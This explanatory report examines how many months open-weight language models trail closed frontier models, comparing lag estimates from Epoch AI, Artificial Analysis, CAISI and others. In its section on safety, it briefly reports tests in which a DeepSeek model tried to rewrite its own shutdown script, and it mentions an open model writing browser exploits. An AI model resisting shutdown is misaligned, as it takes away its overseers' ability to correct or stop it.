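# How far open AI models trail the closed frontier, and whether they will be good enough for most paid work

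## Open, closed and small models, and the argument to be tested

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. People use these models to draft documents, write software and answer customers. A closed model runs only on the servers of its developer or of licensed hosts, and customers send requests to it over the internet. An open-weight model ("open model" for short) is published by its developer as files that anyone can download and run. The frontier is the highest capability of any publicly available model, and the models at the frontier have mostly been closed. Open models reach the same test scores about two to ten months later, according to estimates made in 2026.

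How much the lag matters depends on what people want the models for. Paid work is only part of what a model could conceivably do. Some people conclude from this that open or small models will soon be good enough for most paid work, and that the companies behind the strongest closed models will have little left to sell except help with scientific breakthroughs. Several words in that argument have more than one ordinary meaning.

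### What a developer releases when it opens a model

A language model is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions that turns an input into an output. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them step by step until the network predicts its training text well. The weights contain whatever the model has learned. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes them as "learned parameters that overlay the model architecture to produce an output". It lists the other parts of a model as the architecture (the plan of the network) and the inference code (the program that runs it).

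An open model can spend its first days or weeks as a closed one, so anyone dating its arrival has to choose between the launch of the service and the release of the weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 as a hosted service only. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* promised the full weights by 27 July, and *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reported their release on that day. Moonshot also released a 47-page technical report and six repositories of engineering code, according to a user's inventory titled *Kimi K3*. The successor model followed the same order. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted on 23 October that customers could already use the model through Moonshot's service, with weights due by 4 November. *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026) reported on 5 November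 that the weights were on Hugging Face, the main public library of models.

Anyone who has the files can run the model in private, train it further on their own data, or rent it out to others. The chipmaker NVIDIA, for example, offers Kimi K3 on its own site. Seven outside platforms sold access to Meta's open model from the day Meta announced it in October, according to the company's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Customers can therefore use an open model without downloading it, and they can choose which seller to use. The Chinese developer DeepSeek now treats hosting and downloading as separate releases, each with its own approval, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

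### Why open-weight is not open source

Hardly any of these models are open source in the strict sense, though news reports often call them that. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Weights alone do not make all of that possible, so the definition also requires the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require the data itself. Some training data cannot be shared, and the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* argues that a stricter rule would leave only a tiny niche of systems.

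Developers rarely meet even the milder rule. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, looked at sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that came with the data recipe. But Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

Some licences also restrict commercial use. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone use, modify and sell the model free of charge, with exceptions for large businesses. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is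 exempt from both rules. Meta attaches "limited commercial terms" to Muse Spark Open. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which has almost no conditions.

Even specialists use "open" differently. The analyst firm RedMonk, in *Open and Closed* (2026), calls a model "fully open" if it has a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, whatever the developer has disclosed about training data. DeepSeek's models qualify on that basis. The weights are what count when measuring a lag, because a buyer who wants to run a model needs the files and the right to use them, but not the details of how it was trained.

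### Open does not mean small

Open models can be large. Amazon's open model Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters (roughly another word for weights), according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). But open models have a reputation for being small enough to run on a laptop, and some of the trade press still describes them that way. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, introduced Ergo by saying that solution providers (firms that set up such systems for customers) are interested in "smaller, more customizable models".

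Kimi K3 is larger still, at 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot stores the weights in a four-bit format, as the cloud company Hyperstack explains, so each parameter takes up half a byte. The whole model therefore needs roughly 1.4 terabytes, while a good graphics card in a personal computer holds a few dozen gigabytes at most. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a network with many interchangeable blocks, and it activates only 16 of 896 blocks for each piece of text. NVIDIA puts the number of parameters active at any moment at 104 billion. Using only some of the blocks reduces the computation but not the memory required, because the next piece of text may call for different blocks and the machine has to keep all of them within reach. K3 therefore belongs in a data centre. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, though Northflank, another cloud company,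 points out that Moonshot has published no minimum.

Other open models are small in the ordinary sense. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*, reported that Alibaba planned to open-source both Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and a related model with 27 billion. In the same four-bit format, the smaller model would need about 14 gigabytes of memory and could run on one graphics card. Meta's Muse Spark Open falls between the two, with 816 billion parameters. It runs on two linked Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each.

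Closed models also come in different sizes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have sold cheaper, faster models alongside their flagships for years, though they seldom disclose the models' sizes. A small model here means one that can run on a single server, graphics processor or personal computer, whether it is open or closed. Fitting a model on less hardware reduces its capability. On a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Mozilla put the best model that fits on one server ten points below the top score, and the best that fits on one graphics processor twenty-three points below.

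Open models and small models also save money in different ways. Open weights let rival hosts sell the same model, which reduces the seller's margin but not the cost of the hardware. A small model needs less hardware, so it can stay cheap even if only one company sells it.

### Benchmarks, tokens and agents

Most claims about capability rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real problem reports from software projects, and a model's score is the share it resolves. RedMonk calls benchmarks the "least worst" way to compare models and lists their faults: developers usually report their own scores, results shift with the prompt and the number of attempts, and test questions can end up in the training data. A benchmark also stops distinguishing between good models once they solve nearly all of it, as both open and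 closed models have with GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, including developers, while all or most of those in a held-out benchmark are kept from developers.

AI companies measure and bill text in tokens, each roughly a word or part of one. At launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison. Summarizing a 10,000-token document in 2,000 tokens would cost four cents on Kimi and eight on Claude.

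An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. It takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action, often for minutes or hours. In one of Amazon's (2026) examples, Ergo sorted a weekend's worth of customer support email from a single prompt, with no further human input. Each step uses tokens, so an agent's task can cost much more than a four-cent summary. On Amazon's internal software-engineering test, Ergo took an average of 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task.

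### Who makes them

As of December 2026, the main open developers are Amazon and four Chinese companies, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Moonshot's current flagship is Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai makes the GLM series, now at GLM-5.3. DeepSeek fully released V4-Pro in August and has since updated its lighter Flash models. Amazon joined them on 1 December with Ergo. Meta, the French company Mistral and NVIDIA also publish open models. The leading closed developers are Anthropic (the Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5), OpenAI (the GPT-6 series) and Google (Gemini 4).

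"Open" describes a particular model rather than a company, because a company can release the weights of one model and withhold those of the next. Alibaba published the weights of earlier Qwen flagships, and in August it made the smaller Qwen3.8-Flash downloadable (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model*). But its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, is closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Meta opened Muse Spark but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

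### The argument in five premises

The argument begins with the observation that paid work is a subset of all possible tasks. To get from there to a forecast about which models people will use, one needs five premises:

1. Open models reach each level of the closed frontier after a short delay.
2. For a given paid task there is a level of capability beyond which more capability adds little.
3. For most paid tasks, that level is within reach of open or small models.
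4. Buyers will then take the cheaper model.
5. The tasks left over are mainly scientific breakthroughs.

The level in premise 2 is the task's threshold. If closed models first reach the threshold for a task, such as checking invoices against contracts, at time T, and the lag is L months, then under premise 1 open models reach it at T + L. In between, closed sellers face no competition from open models for that task. If closed models reach the threshold in January and the lag is four months, this period lasts until May. Closed models have improved by then, but under premise 2 the improvement is worth little to a buyer who only wants invoices checked, and under premise 4 that buyer switches to an open model. Without premise 2, the period might never end, because the buyer might keep paying for whatever the newest closed model does better.

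Premise 3 is about where the thresholds lie. Even if every task has one, most could be beyond anything that open developers can build soon. The premise also needs to specify whether "most" refers to the number of tasks, the hours people spend on them or the money paid for them, since a few tasks could account for much of the money. "Open or small" also covers two cases, because Kimi K3 running in a data centre might be able to do a task that no model small enough to run on a desktop computer can do.

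Premise 4 is about buyers, and could be false even if the first three premises were true. Premise 5 doesn't follow from the first four either, because cheaper models could take over most paid work and leave mainly work that has little to do with science, such as very long software projects.

### What depends on the answer

Closed developers recover the cost of training a model by charging more for access than the model costs to run. Once an open model can do the same job, any host can sell access to it without having paid for the training, which is why Chang presents the release of Kimi K3's weights as a challenge to the economics of closed American models. If the five premises hold, a closed developer can charge a premium on most tasks only for the length of the lag. Open developers appear to have a similar problem, since Moonshot's licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate with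 it.

A government or a developer can switch off a closed model. A month before K3's launch, the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have copied its files, but governments can still restrict who buys or exports it. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, describe a US order restricting DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement, and a Chinese proposal to require government approval before companies share frontier models abroad, though with automatic approval for open-source technology.

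The lag also determines how long a dangerous ability stays behind a company's safeguards before anyone can download it. *Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch AI's research, puts open models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities and ranks GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model in that area. In an October 2026 report, Epoch's researchers found that GLM-5.3 could use Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet delivered to users to create working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

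A closed developer can put filters around a model and cut off customers who misuse it, but someone who runs downloaded weights can leave the filters out. In tests by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's filters on and in 40% without them, ChinaTechNews reported. To deal with this problem, Moonshot changed the model itself by cutting hacking data before it released the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

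## How a lag in months is calculated

The first premise of the argument, that open models reach each closed level after a short delay, needs a number. The raw material is a list of release dates and scores, such as this invented one:

| Release date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Closed model A | 100 |
| 1 April | Closed model B | 110 |
| 1 July | Closed model C | 120 |
| 1 August | Open model X | 110 |
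| 1 October | Closed model D | 130 |

On 1 August the best closed model is C, with 120, and the best open model is X, with 110. The vertical gap is the difference in score on the same day, here 10 points. The horizontal gap is the difference in time. A closed model first reached 110 on 1 April, when B came out, so X is four months behind. (The names come from a chart with dates along the bottom and scores up the side.)

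Different events change the two gaps. Nothing comes out in August or September, so the vertical gap stays at 10 points while the horizontal gap grows to six months. Then D comes out on 1 October and doubles the vertical gap to 20 points. The horizontal gap doesn't change that day, because closed models first reached 110 on 1 April. Whether open models lost ground that week therefore depends on which gap is used.

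A small change in score can also change the horizontal gap a lot. If X had scored one point higher, at 111, the first closed model to match it would have been C, on 1 July, instead of B, and the lag would have been one month instead of four.

Even so, months are easier to interpret than points. *General capability and capabilities generally*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "there is no good y-axis for AI capability", since someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets four. A month is the same length on every test, and is also the unit that matters to a closed developer wondering how long it can charge a premium.

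### Looking back and looking ahead

X's figure of four months is the age of the closed model that today's best open model equals. A buyer deciding whether to wait for a cheaper model needs to know when an open model will equal today's best closed model. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the team that runs the coding benchmark WeirdML, distinguishes the backward-looking question from the forward-looking one and points out that only the backward-looking question can be answered now.

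Its example is a pair of early reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's open model R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. Anyone could calculate that backward-looking lag in January 2025, but the same figure was also the answer to the forward-looking question in September 2024, when nobody knew it. Likewise, no open model has yet matched today's best closed model, so nobody knows how long that lag will be.

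Averaging only the forward-looking lags that have already ended makes the recent lag look too short. Among closed models released in the past four months, only lags shorter than four months can have ended, so the average leaves out the slower cases. The WeirdML team avoids this by assigning each lag to the open model's date. It sets thresholds on each of 17 benchmarks, usually at every five percentage points, and measures the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open model doing so.

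This works only if someone has run all the important models on the benchmark. If the first closed model able to cross a threshold was never tested, the closed crossing is dated too late and the measured lag is too short. The team had Claude Opus 4.7 check each crossing for this problem and overruled it in some cases, always to include a data point.

### Putting different tests on one scale

A single benchmark can seldom be used to track the lag for years, because it is too hard for every model at first and too easy for the good ones later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using item response theory (IRT). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, IRT comes from educational testing, where it made it possible to compare students who had taken different exams.

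In its simplest form, IRT gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. The chance p of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. It is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below.

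Suppose Anna took only the spring exam and Ben only the autumn exam, and both got 73%. These results alone can't show who is better. But Carla took both, and got 50% in spring and 27% in autumn. So the spring exam's difficulty equals Carla's ability, and the autumn exam is one unit harder. Anna's ability is one unit above the spring exam's difficulty, and Ben's is one unit above the autumn exam's, so Ben is one unit better than Anna.

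The ECI does this with models and whole benchmarks. Its formula is

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply it separates models near its own level. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that together best fit a large table of results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, calls this "stitching" benchmarks together. The fit uses no release dates, so nothing in the method forces newer models to score higher.

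The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. How much a point changes a benchmark score depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch gives WeirdML and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. By the formula, a model 4 points above that difficulty and one 4 points below it should score about 70% and 30% on ARC-AGI, but 58% and 42% on WeirdML.

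### Epoch's calculation of May 2026

On 29 May 2026 Epoch AI used the index to estimate the average lag for 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it took the open model with the highest ECI score so far. It then found the most recent day on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better than that open model. The lag is the number of days between the two dates, and the headline figure is the average over the period.

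On the last day, 28 May, the best open model was Kimi K2.6, with a score of 151.6. GPT-5.5 Pro led the frontier with 159.4, so the vertical gap was about 8 points. The first closed model to score higher than Kimi K2.6 was Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google released on 18 November 2025. Before that date, the leaders had scored about 150. On the plain scores, the lag was therefore 191 days, a little over six months.

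Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch draws results at random from its full set of benchmark scores, putting each one back before the next draw, so some results appear more than once and others not at all. It then fits the ECI again to this "bootstrap sample", and repeats the process many times to see how much each model's score depends on which results happen to be in the data. Epoch compares the open and the closed model within each sample, and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of them.

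That rule is lenient. With 1,000 samples, an open model that won 60 comparisons and lost 940 would count as level. If Kimi K2.6 passed this test against GPT-5.2 Pro, which led from December, but failed it against GPT-5.3 Codex, which took the lead on 5 February, its lag on 28 May would be 112 days instead of 191.

Over the whole period, Epoch found an average lag of four months and an average vertical gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11). The lag rises to six months if the open model's own estimate must be strictly higher than the closed model's.

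Six months seems a safer figure than four for the argument about paid work, which depends on when open models actually reach a given level. The four-month figure treats two models as equal when there is no proof that the closed one is better. Models that have taken fewer tests also have noisier scores and can win more comparisons by chance, so thin testing of open models can make the lag look shorter. Epoch itself thinks its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models. The US government's estimate is also longer, at about eight months.

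In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag at three months, rounded down from 3.5, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The vertical gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The calculation also ignored small differences in score, so it counted DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as having caught up with GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months.

Epoch describes the May lag of four months as slightly larger than the October lag of three, but the two are not directly comparable. The October study covered almost three years, from January 2023, and averaged over ECI levels instead of days. Four months also lies well inside the October estimate's interval. The increase is therefore poor evidence that open models fell further behind.

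### Why dividing points by speed gives seven months

Dividing the gap in points by the frontier's yearly gain gives a quick check on the May result. The frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to a September 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. At that rate, a gap of 8 points equals 8/14 of a year of progress, or about seven months, which is nearly twice the published lag.

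Most of the difference comes from the 5% rule, since the stricter version of Epoch's own calculation already gives six months. The rest is about what one would expect from treating the frontier's progress as a steady rise of a little over a point each month. The frontier stays flat until a developer releases a better model, and it rises much faster in some periods than in others. Between Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it rose at about 20 points a year on Epoch's September scores. At that rate, 8 points correspond to less than five months.

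The scores of old models also change, because Epoch refits the index as new results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro led Kimi K2.6 by 7.8 points in the May data and by 10.7 points in the September data, though both models had come out in April. Dividing by 14 would now give nine months for the same pair. The horizontal gap on the plain scores did not change, because Gemini 3 Pro was still the first closed model to beat Kimi K2.6. The division is a useful check on the order of magnitude, but the dates are better evidence.

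### Counts built on the Artificial Analysis indices

The other common source of scores is Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index combines nine difficult evaluations into one number. On 17 June 2026, the developer yaroslavvb (2026) used version 4.1 of this index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* to measure the lag of the 23 open models, out of 324, that had beaten all earlier open ones. Each model's lag was the time since any closed model had first reached the same score. The lag was 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, which matched GPT-5.4. The shortest lag was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the longest was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

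The ECI gives longer lags than the Intelligence Index for the same models. On Epoch's September scores, DeepSeek V4 Pro (149.2) had not quite reached GPT-5 (150), which came out 260 days earlier. This puts its lag at release at eight and a half months, against 2.2 on the Intelligence Index. For GLM-5.2, the ECI gives almost seven months, against 3.4. Both indexes' lags are calculated by the same subtraction, so the difference comes from how the indexes rate the models. Because this difference is larger than the one made by the 5% rule, a quoted lag needs to come with the name of its index.

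The version of the index also matters. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), from the end of April, Kimi K2.6 scored 54 and the leading closed model, GPT-5.5, scored 60. On version 4.1 in June, the highest score of any open model was 51. The score was lower because the index had changed, not because open models had got worse. In July, Kimi K3 was only 3 points behind the top score, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. By December its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The index is now at version 5.0.1, so those figures don't show that the gap quadrupled in five months.

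Artificial Analysis has a second scale, the Progress Index, for comparisons over time. Its *AI Trends* describes the index as an IRT estimate of general capability across the firm's evaluations, so the method resembles the ECI's. Sebastian Raschka, who writes books about building language models, used the index to calculate the lag on 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the first day that a publicly available closed model matched or exceeded the open model's score. This is in effect Epoch's stricter rule, so Raschka's figures should be compared with Epoch's six-month figure rather than its four-month one.

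| Open model | Progress Index score | Closed model that first reached it | Lag when weights came out | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days (4 November) | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days (1 December) | 177 days |

Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open ones, so on 3 December open models as a whole lagged by 93 days, about three months. Ergo's 177 days are the lag of the best American open model.

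Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew by 29 days between 4 November and 3 December because no better open model came out in that time. The same thing happened to model X in August and September, and it happens after every release. The lag of the open frontier grows by one day per day, then drops when the next strong open model comes out. Figures taken only on release days, such as yaroslavvb's, therefore measure the lag at its low points. Raschka's release-day figures for earlier models include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. A buyer checking on an ordinary day will usually find a longer lag than the one measured at the latest release.

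Raschka measures the lag to the release of the weights, which puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind. Moonshot launched the hosted service earlier, on 23 October, so for someone who only wants a cheap hosted service, the relevant lag is 52 days.

### A newer figure from Epoch's data

Epoch's May estimate is still its latest for general capability, but the scores it published in September allow a newer calculation under the stricter rule. Kimi K3 scored 157.3, and the first closed model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro, with 158.6. GPT-5.4 Pro was released on 5 March 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights 144 days later, on 27 July.

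The day before, the best open model was still GLM-5.2. It scored 152.0, below Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November, so the open frontier was 250 days behind. The new release cut the lag to less than five months. By 1 September, with no better open model in the data, the lag had grown back to 180 days. The average lag over every day from 29 May to 1 September is about six and a half months, with a vertical gap of 8.5 points. Both figures are close to what Epoch found for the first five months of the year under the same strict rule.

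The lag can also depend on a single entry in the table, as it does for Kimi K3. Raschka's figure of 95 days counts from 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, while the ECI's 144 days count from the release of GPT-5.4 Pro. That was a premium version of GPT-5.4, and the ordinary version scored 156.5, just below Kimi K3. Without the premium version, the first closed model above Kimi K3 on the ECI is also GPT-5.5, and both indices give a lag of 95 days. Whether to include GPT-5.4 Pro depends on the question. It belongs in a measure of the best model on sale, but a company choosing a model for routine work might never have considered it.

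A general score also averages over abilities with different lags. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) got the date in its title by extending one Artificial Analysis trend line until the lag reached zero. Doubleword warned that a single benchmark gives an incomplete picture, and repeated the exercise for 18 Artificial Analysis benchmarks. Epoch AI puts the general lag at four months but found longer lags for two narrower abilities. The lag in cyber capabilities is six to seven months, and in September Epoch found that open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, a test on which AI scores had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months.

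## Why unseen tests show a longer lag than public ones

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. The model was about two months behind the best closed models, according to the scores in the company's own technical report. A week later, a US government agency put it eight months behind, using a different set of tests that included two whose questions are not public.

### The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

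The agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce and has published evaluations of Chinese models since 2025. That year, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's earlier models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. For V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five domains. The held-out ones were a restricted set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which test abstract reasoning, and PortBench, which CAISI built. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes.

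| Domain | Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 87% | 90% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 74% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 41% | 44% |
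| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | no result | 46% |
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% | 32% |

V4 Pro nearly ties GPT-5.5 on mathematics, but scores on those tests are already near the maximum. A model can lead one that scores 97% by at most three points, however much better it is. The two software tests make a fairer comparison because scores on them aren't close to the maximum. V4 Pro is 7 points behind on SWE-bench Verified, which anyone can download, and 34 points behind on PortBench.

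CAISI combined the results using item response theory, giving each domain equal weight. On its scale, a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, so on a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro's overall level was close to that of GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

Part of the contrast between public and unseen tests probably comes from the tasks themselves, because weaker models, open or closed, fall further behind on long and difficult ones. GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap closed model from OpenAI, has almost the same profile as DeepSeek's V4 Pro. It is 8 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 37 behind on PortBench. V4 Pro's widest gap, 39 points, is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of security puzzles that CAISI does not count as held out. CAISI allowed twice as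 many tokens for PortBench and the security puzzles as for SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that they are longer jobs. The table alone is not enough to separate the effect of longer, harder tasks from that of DeepSeek training its model to pass public tests.

A similar disagreement arose over GLM-5.2 in June. Its developer, Z.ai, placed its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), completed in July, found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a model about six months older. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 78% for GPT-5.5, and CAISI rated it significantly below the older Opus 4.6.

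The drop in the lag from eight months to six is weak evidence that open models had gained ground. GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro on PortBench, where their scores were within each other's margin of error. The July set also left out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weak domains, and added a new cyber benchmark.

CAISI's lags are longer than the developers claim, but they are close to those the Epoch Capabilities Index gives for the same two models. The Artificial Analysis index gives much shorter lags, which are closer to DeepSeek's own figures.

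In late 2025, CAISI had found the same unevenness in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 93% on the SMT mathematics test, compared with GPT-5's 92%, but only 40% on the security benchmark Cybench, where GPT-5 scored about 74%.

### Seventeen benchmarks, private and public

Two private tests and one agency are a small sample. *How far behind are open models?*, a study by the WeirdML team published on the forum LessWrong, covers eight private and nine public benchmarks and about 110 threshold crossings. Open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

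These figures can be longer than the newest open model's lag on its release day. Suppose closed models crossed 20% on some test in January and 30% in June, and an open model arrives in November with 32%. The study records a ten-month lag for the 20% mark, which no earlier open model had reached, and a five-month lag for the 30% mark, though the new model is only about five months behind. One reader asked how Kimi K2.5 could appear as ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2, and the reply gave this explanation. The study counts each pair of models only once per benchmark, so a big jump doesn't produce duplicates.

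The same rule applies to both kinds of test, so it doesn't by itself explain why lags on private tests are almost twice as long. It could contribute where testers run few open models, because each one they do run tends to pass several old thresholds at once.

WeirdML is one of the private benchmarks. It asks a model to write programs that learn from strange datasets, with five tries per run to improve its code. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an earlier analysis by the team, used 19 such tasks. It found that DeepSeek R1 had not caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning models, and that no open model had matched o1 even eleven months after the preview version came out. On several other benchmarks, R1 had reached o1-preview's scores in 4.3 months. The measured lag behind the same OpenAI advance was therefore more than twice as long on WeirdML.

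Public and unseen tests also differ in who ran them. Independent testers ran every model through the same set-up on WeirdML, the trick-question test SimpleBench, and the research organisation METR's tests of how long a task a model can complete. Several public benchmarks depend heavily on scores that developers reported or outsiders submitted. On Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of very hard academic questions, developers reported every score with which an open model first crossed a threshold. A developer can choose favourable settings for its own model, so the reporting, rather than the questions being public, may explain some of the difference between the 4–6 month lag on public tests and the 8–10 month lag on unseen ones.

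### How training towards a test shortens the lag

A benchmark is useful because its questions represent many others that it doesn't include. Once the questions are public, a developer can raise a model's score by more than the model's ability improves. In the crudest case, this happens by accident when questions and answers circulate online, the developer fails to filter them out of the training text, and the model memorizes some of them.

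Developers can also have a model practise for a public test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that developers can easily raise their scores on public benchmarks by building training environments that closely mimic the tasks. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. SWE-bench Verified, for example, draws its problems from twelve well-known software projects, so a developer could collect other problem reports from those projects and let its model practise on them. The model would really get better at fixing bugs in those projects, and probably somewhat better at programming in general, but it would gain less on a job like PortBench.

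This affects the measured lag only if open developers gain more from it than closed ones. Suppose the closed frontier rises by 3 points a month on a public test, and practice adds 6 points to every closed model and 12 to every open one. The extra 6 points make the open models look two months closer than they are. On a held-out test, neither group gains points from practice, so the measured lag is two months longer.

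The evidence that open developers focus more on benchmark scores is mostly informed opinion. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Chinese open developers do so slightly more than American closed ones, according to bayesiansapien's *My Bets on Open Models, Mid-2026* (2026). 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, another summary of the same predictions, quotes him as calling closed models "more robust and generally useful" than open models with similar scores. Lambert's own estimate of the lag covers a much wider range than most. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts open models 6 to 18 months behind throughout their history.

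Cloutier and colleagues assembled a set of newer benchmarks for agents, partly to limit memorisation, and found that Kimi K3 might score higher on it than Claude Fable 5. They still preferred Fable for their own daily work, which they attributed partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to the difference between benchmarks and real work.

A developer also chooses which results to publish, which can make a model look closer to the frontier than it is. DeepSeek's report featured benchmarks on which V4 Pro was roughly level with the best American models. CAISI's tests included several benchmarks that the report left out, and V4 Pro did worse on them. DeepSeek's numbers were not false, since CAISI repeated its GPQA-Diamond test and got the same result. CAISI also says that it committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked them for their results.

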